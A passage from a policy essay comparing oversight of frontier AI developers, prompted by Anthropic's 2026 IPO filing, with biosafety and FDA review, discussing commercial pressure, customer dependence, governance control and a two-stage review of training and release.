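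On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 less optimistically, as saying that Anthropic will slow the general pace of development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own research. The promise and his reading can both be true until a model needs a longer delay than Anthropic is willing to concede to its rivals, and nobody will know before then which commitment is stronger.

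### When the experiment is also the product

Researchers made H5N1 strains that spread between ferrets to learn which mutations mattered. The strains had no buyers, so the researchers could leave them in a freezer once they had the answer. A frontier AI developer sells access to the same model weights it tests, so it would lose most of their value if it withheld them.

The ability that worries a reviewer may also be the one customers want most. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to a bank's security team for the same reason it is useful to a thief. Developers can try to refuse the thief while serving the bank, but they can't easily remove the ability without losing sales. A biosafety committee has an easier task when it asks a virologist to use a weakened strain, because the virologist may still be able to answer the scientific question.

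This also affects how a company is likely to treat an ambiguous test result. A university that decides a borderline experiment is safe gains little more than the ability to do it, while the same decision may be worth billions of dollars to an AI company. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety may not keep up. He considers this a governance problem rather than an ordinary technology risk.

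### Customers and shareholders who depend on a model

More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star. A year earlier, Anthropic had just over 950 customers in total paying that much. Kahawatungu reports a retention rate of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as the year before.

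Restricting something becomes more disruptive as more people need it. Once thousands of businesses have built a model into their work, a regulator can't withdraw it without disrupting them. The CDC left the COVID-19 virus off the select agent list for a similar reason.

Customers depend on the models they already use. If a government delays a model that nobody outside the company has used, no hospital or bank has to change its systems. Reviewers therefore have much more freedom to refuse a model before its release than afterwards.

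Shareholders now also have money at stake. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, raised in June. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then buy the shares on behalf of ordinary savers, and a government that stopped a training run might reduce the value of those savers' pensions.

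### What large companies make easier

Size also has advantages for oversight. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue held for a year, 1% of it would be about $680 million. At $500,000 a person, that would pay for more than 1,300 full-time examiners, compared with the six METR staff who now work inside the company. The money would have to go through a public body or a common fund so that the examiners didn't depend on the company they were examining. There are only about five frontier developers, and they could pay for very thorough supervision, whereas few universities could spare 1% of their income to supervise a handful of experiments.

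Large companies are also worth suing. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company with more than $100 billion in cash has good reason to avoid damages that a small laboratory could not pay. Even that sum would not cover the harm from a pandemic, so liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

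Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. The length is weak evidence of caution. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that companies commonly publish long lists of risks, and a company that has warned investors about a risk is harder to sue if it occurs.

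Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. This shared risk gives each company a reason to want its rivals supervised. But because a careless company bears only part of the damage it causes, concern for reputation alone will not make every company careful enough.

Shareholders can't do much to make Anthropic safer or more reckless. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic considers this control necessary to reduce the risks of AI, but it protects the managers from investors who want more caution as much as from those who want faster releases. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks was designed for good corporate governance rather than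 AI safety.

A company's size changes what restraint costs and what the company can afford, but it doesn't determine what the managers decide. Anthropic made its pledge to pause in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million, and withdrew it early in 2026, after a year in which it earned more than 100 times as much. But after it had grown, it also stopped the initial training of a new model for over a month to protect its weights.

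### Privately funded biology as a precedent

Private companies were doing risky biology research long before any were training frontier AI models. The 2017 White House guidance behind P3CO covered only federally funded work, because officials understood that the federal government funded most research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Five years later, White House officials could not tell GAO how much of this research was privately funded.

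Government contracts have not filled the gap in oversight. GAO's second audit found that HHS's preparedness agency, which pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments, rejects any proposal that involves gain-of-function research. A company can still fund such research itself.

Rules tied to federal funding miss a substantial minority of American pathogen research. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy, issued nine years after P3CO began, did not close this gap. Similar rules for AI would miss nearly all frontier development.

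After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the select agent rules to everyone who holds a listed agent, including private laboratories. This is only one case, but it suggests that voluntary measures may remain the norm in AI until an incident causes serious harm. AI could turn out differently because frontier developers are much more conspicuous than a private virology laboratory, though they also have far more money to spend on opposing rules.

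### Research review for training, product approval for release

Biotechnology companies face much stricter rules for selling products than for doing research. A company may be able to alter a virus in its own laboratory without federal review, but it can't sell a vaccine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. New medicines, like frontier AI models, are both studied in experiments and sold as products, yet they are still reviewed, so commercial pressure alone doesn't make review impossible.

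The FDA reviews medicines at two points. A company that wants to test a new drug in people sends the agency its plan and can start the trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug, and the agency aims to decide on a standard application within ten months. Companies accept the wait because competitors face the same rules and patents protect much of their revenue.

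A similar division would suit AI in some ways. Before a large training run, reviewers could examine the test environment, the monitoring and the conditions for stopping, and the company could start after 30 days if nobody objected. It could submit its plan while still finishing the previous model, so it might lose little time. Before release, regulators could test the finished model for its intended uses. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to apply too.

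Product approval alone would not have covered the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not plan to release them. Similarly, a laboratory virus can infect people without becoming a product.

Neither type of review deals well with a model that a company uses internally. A drug company earns nothing from a medicine until it can sell it, so the FDA can make the company wait. An AI company, however, can use an unreleased model for its own research. If that work became valuable enough, the company might postpone its application and keep using the model.
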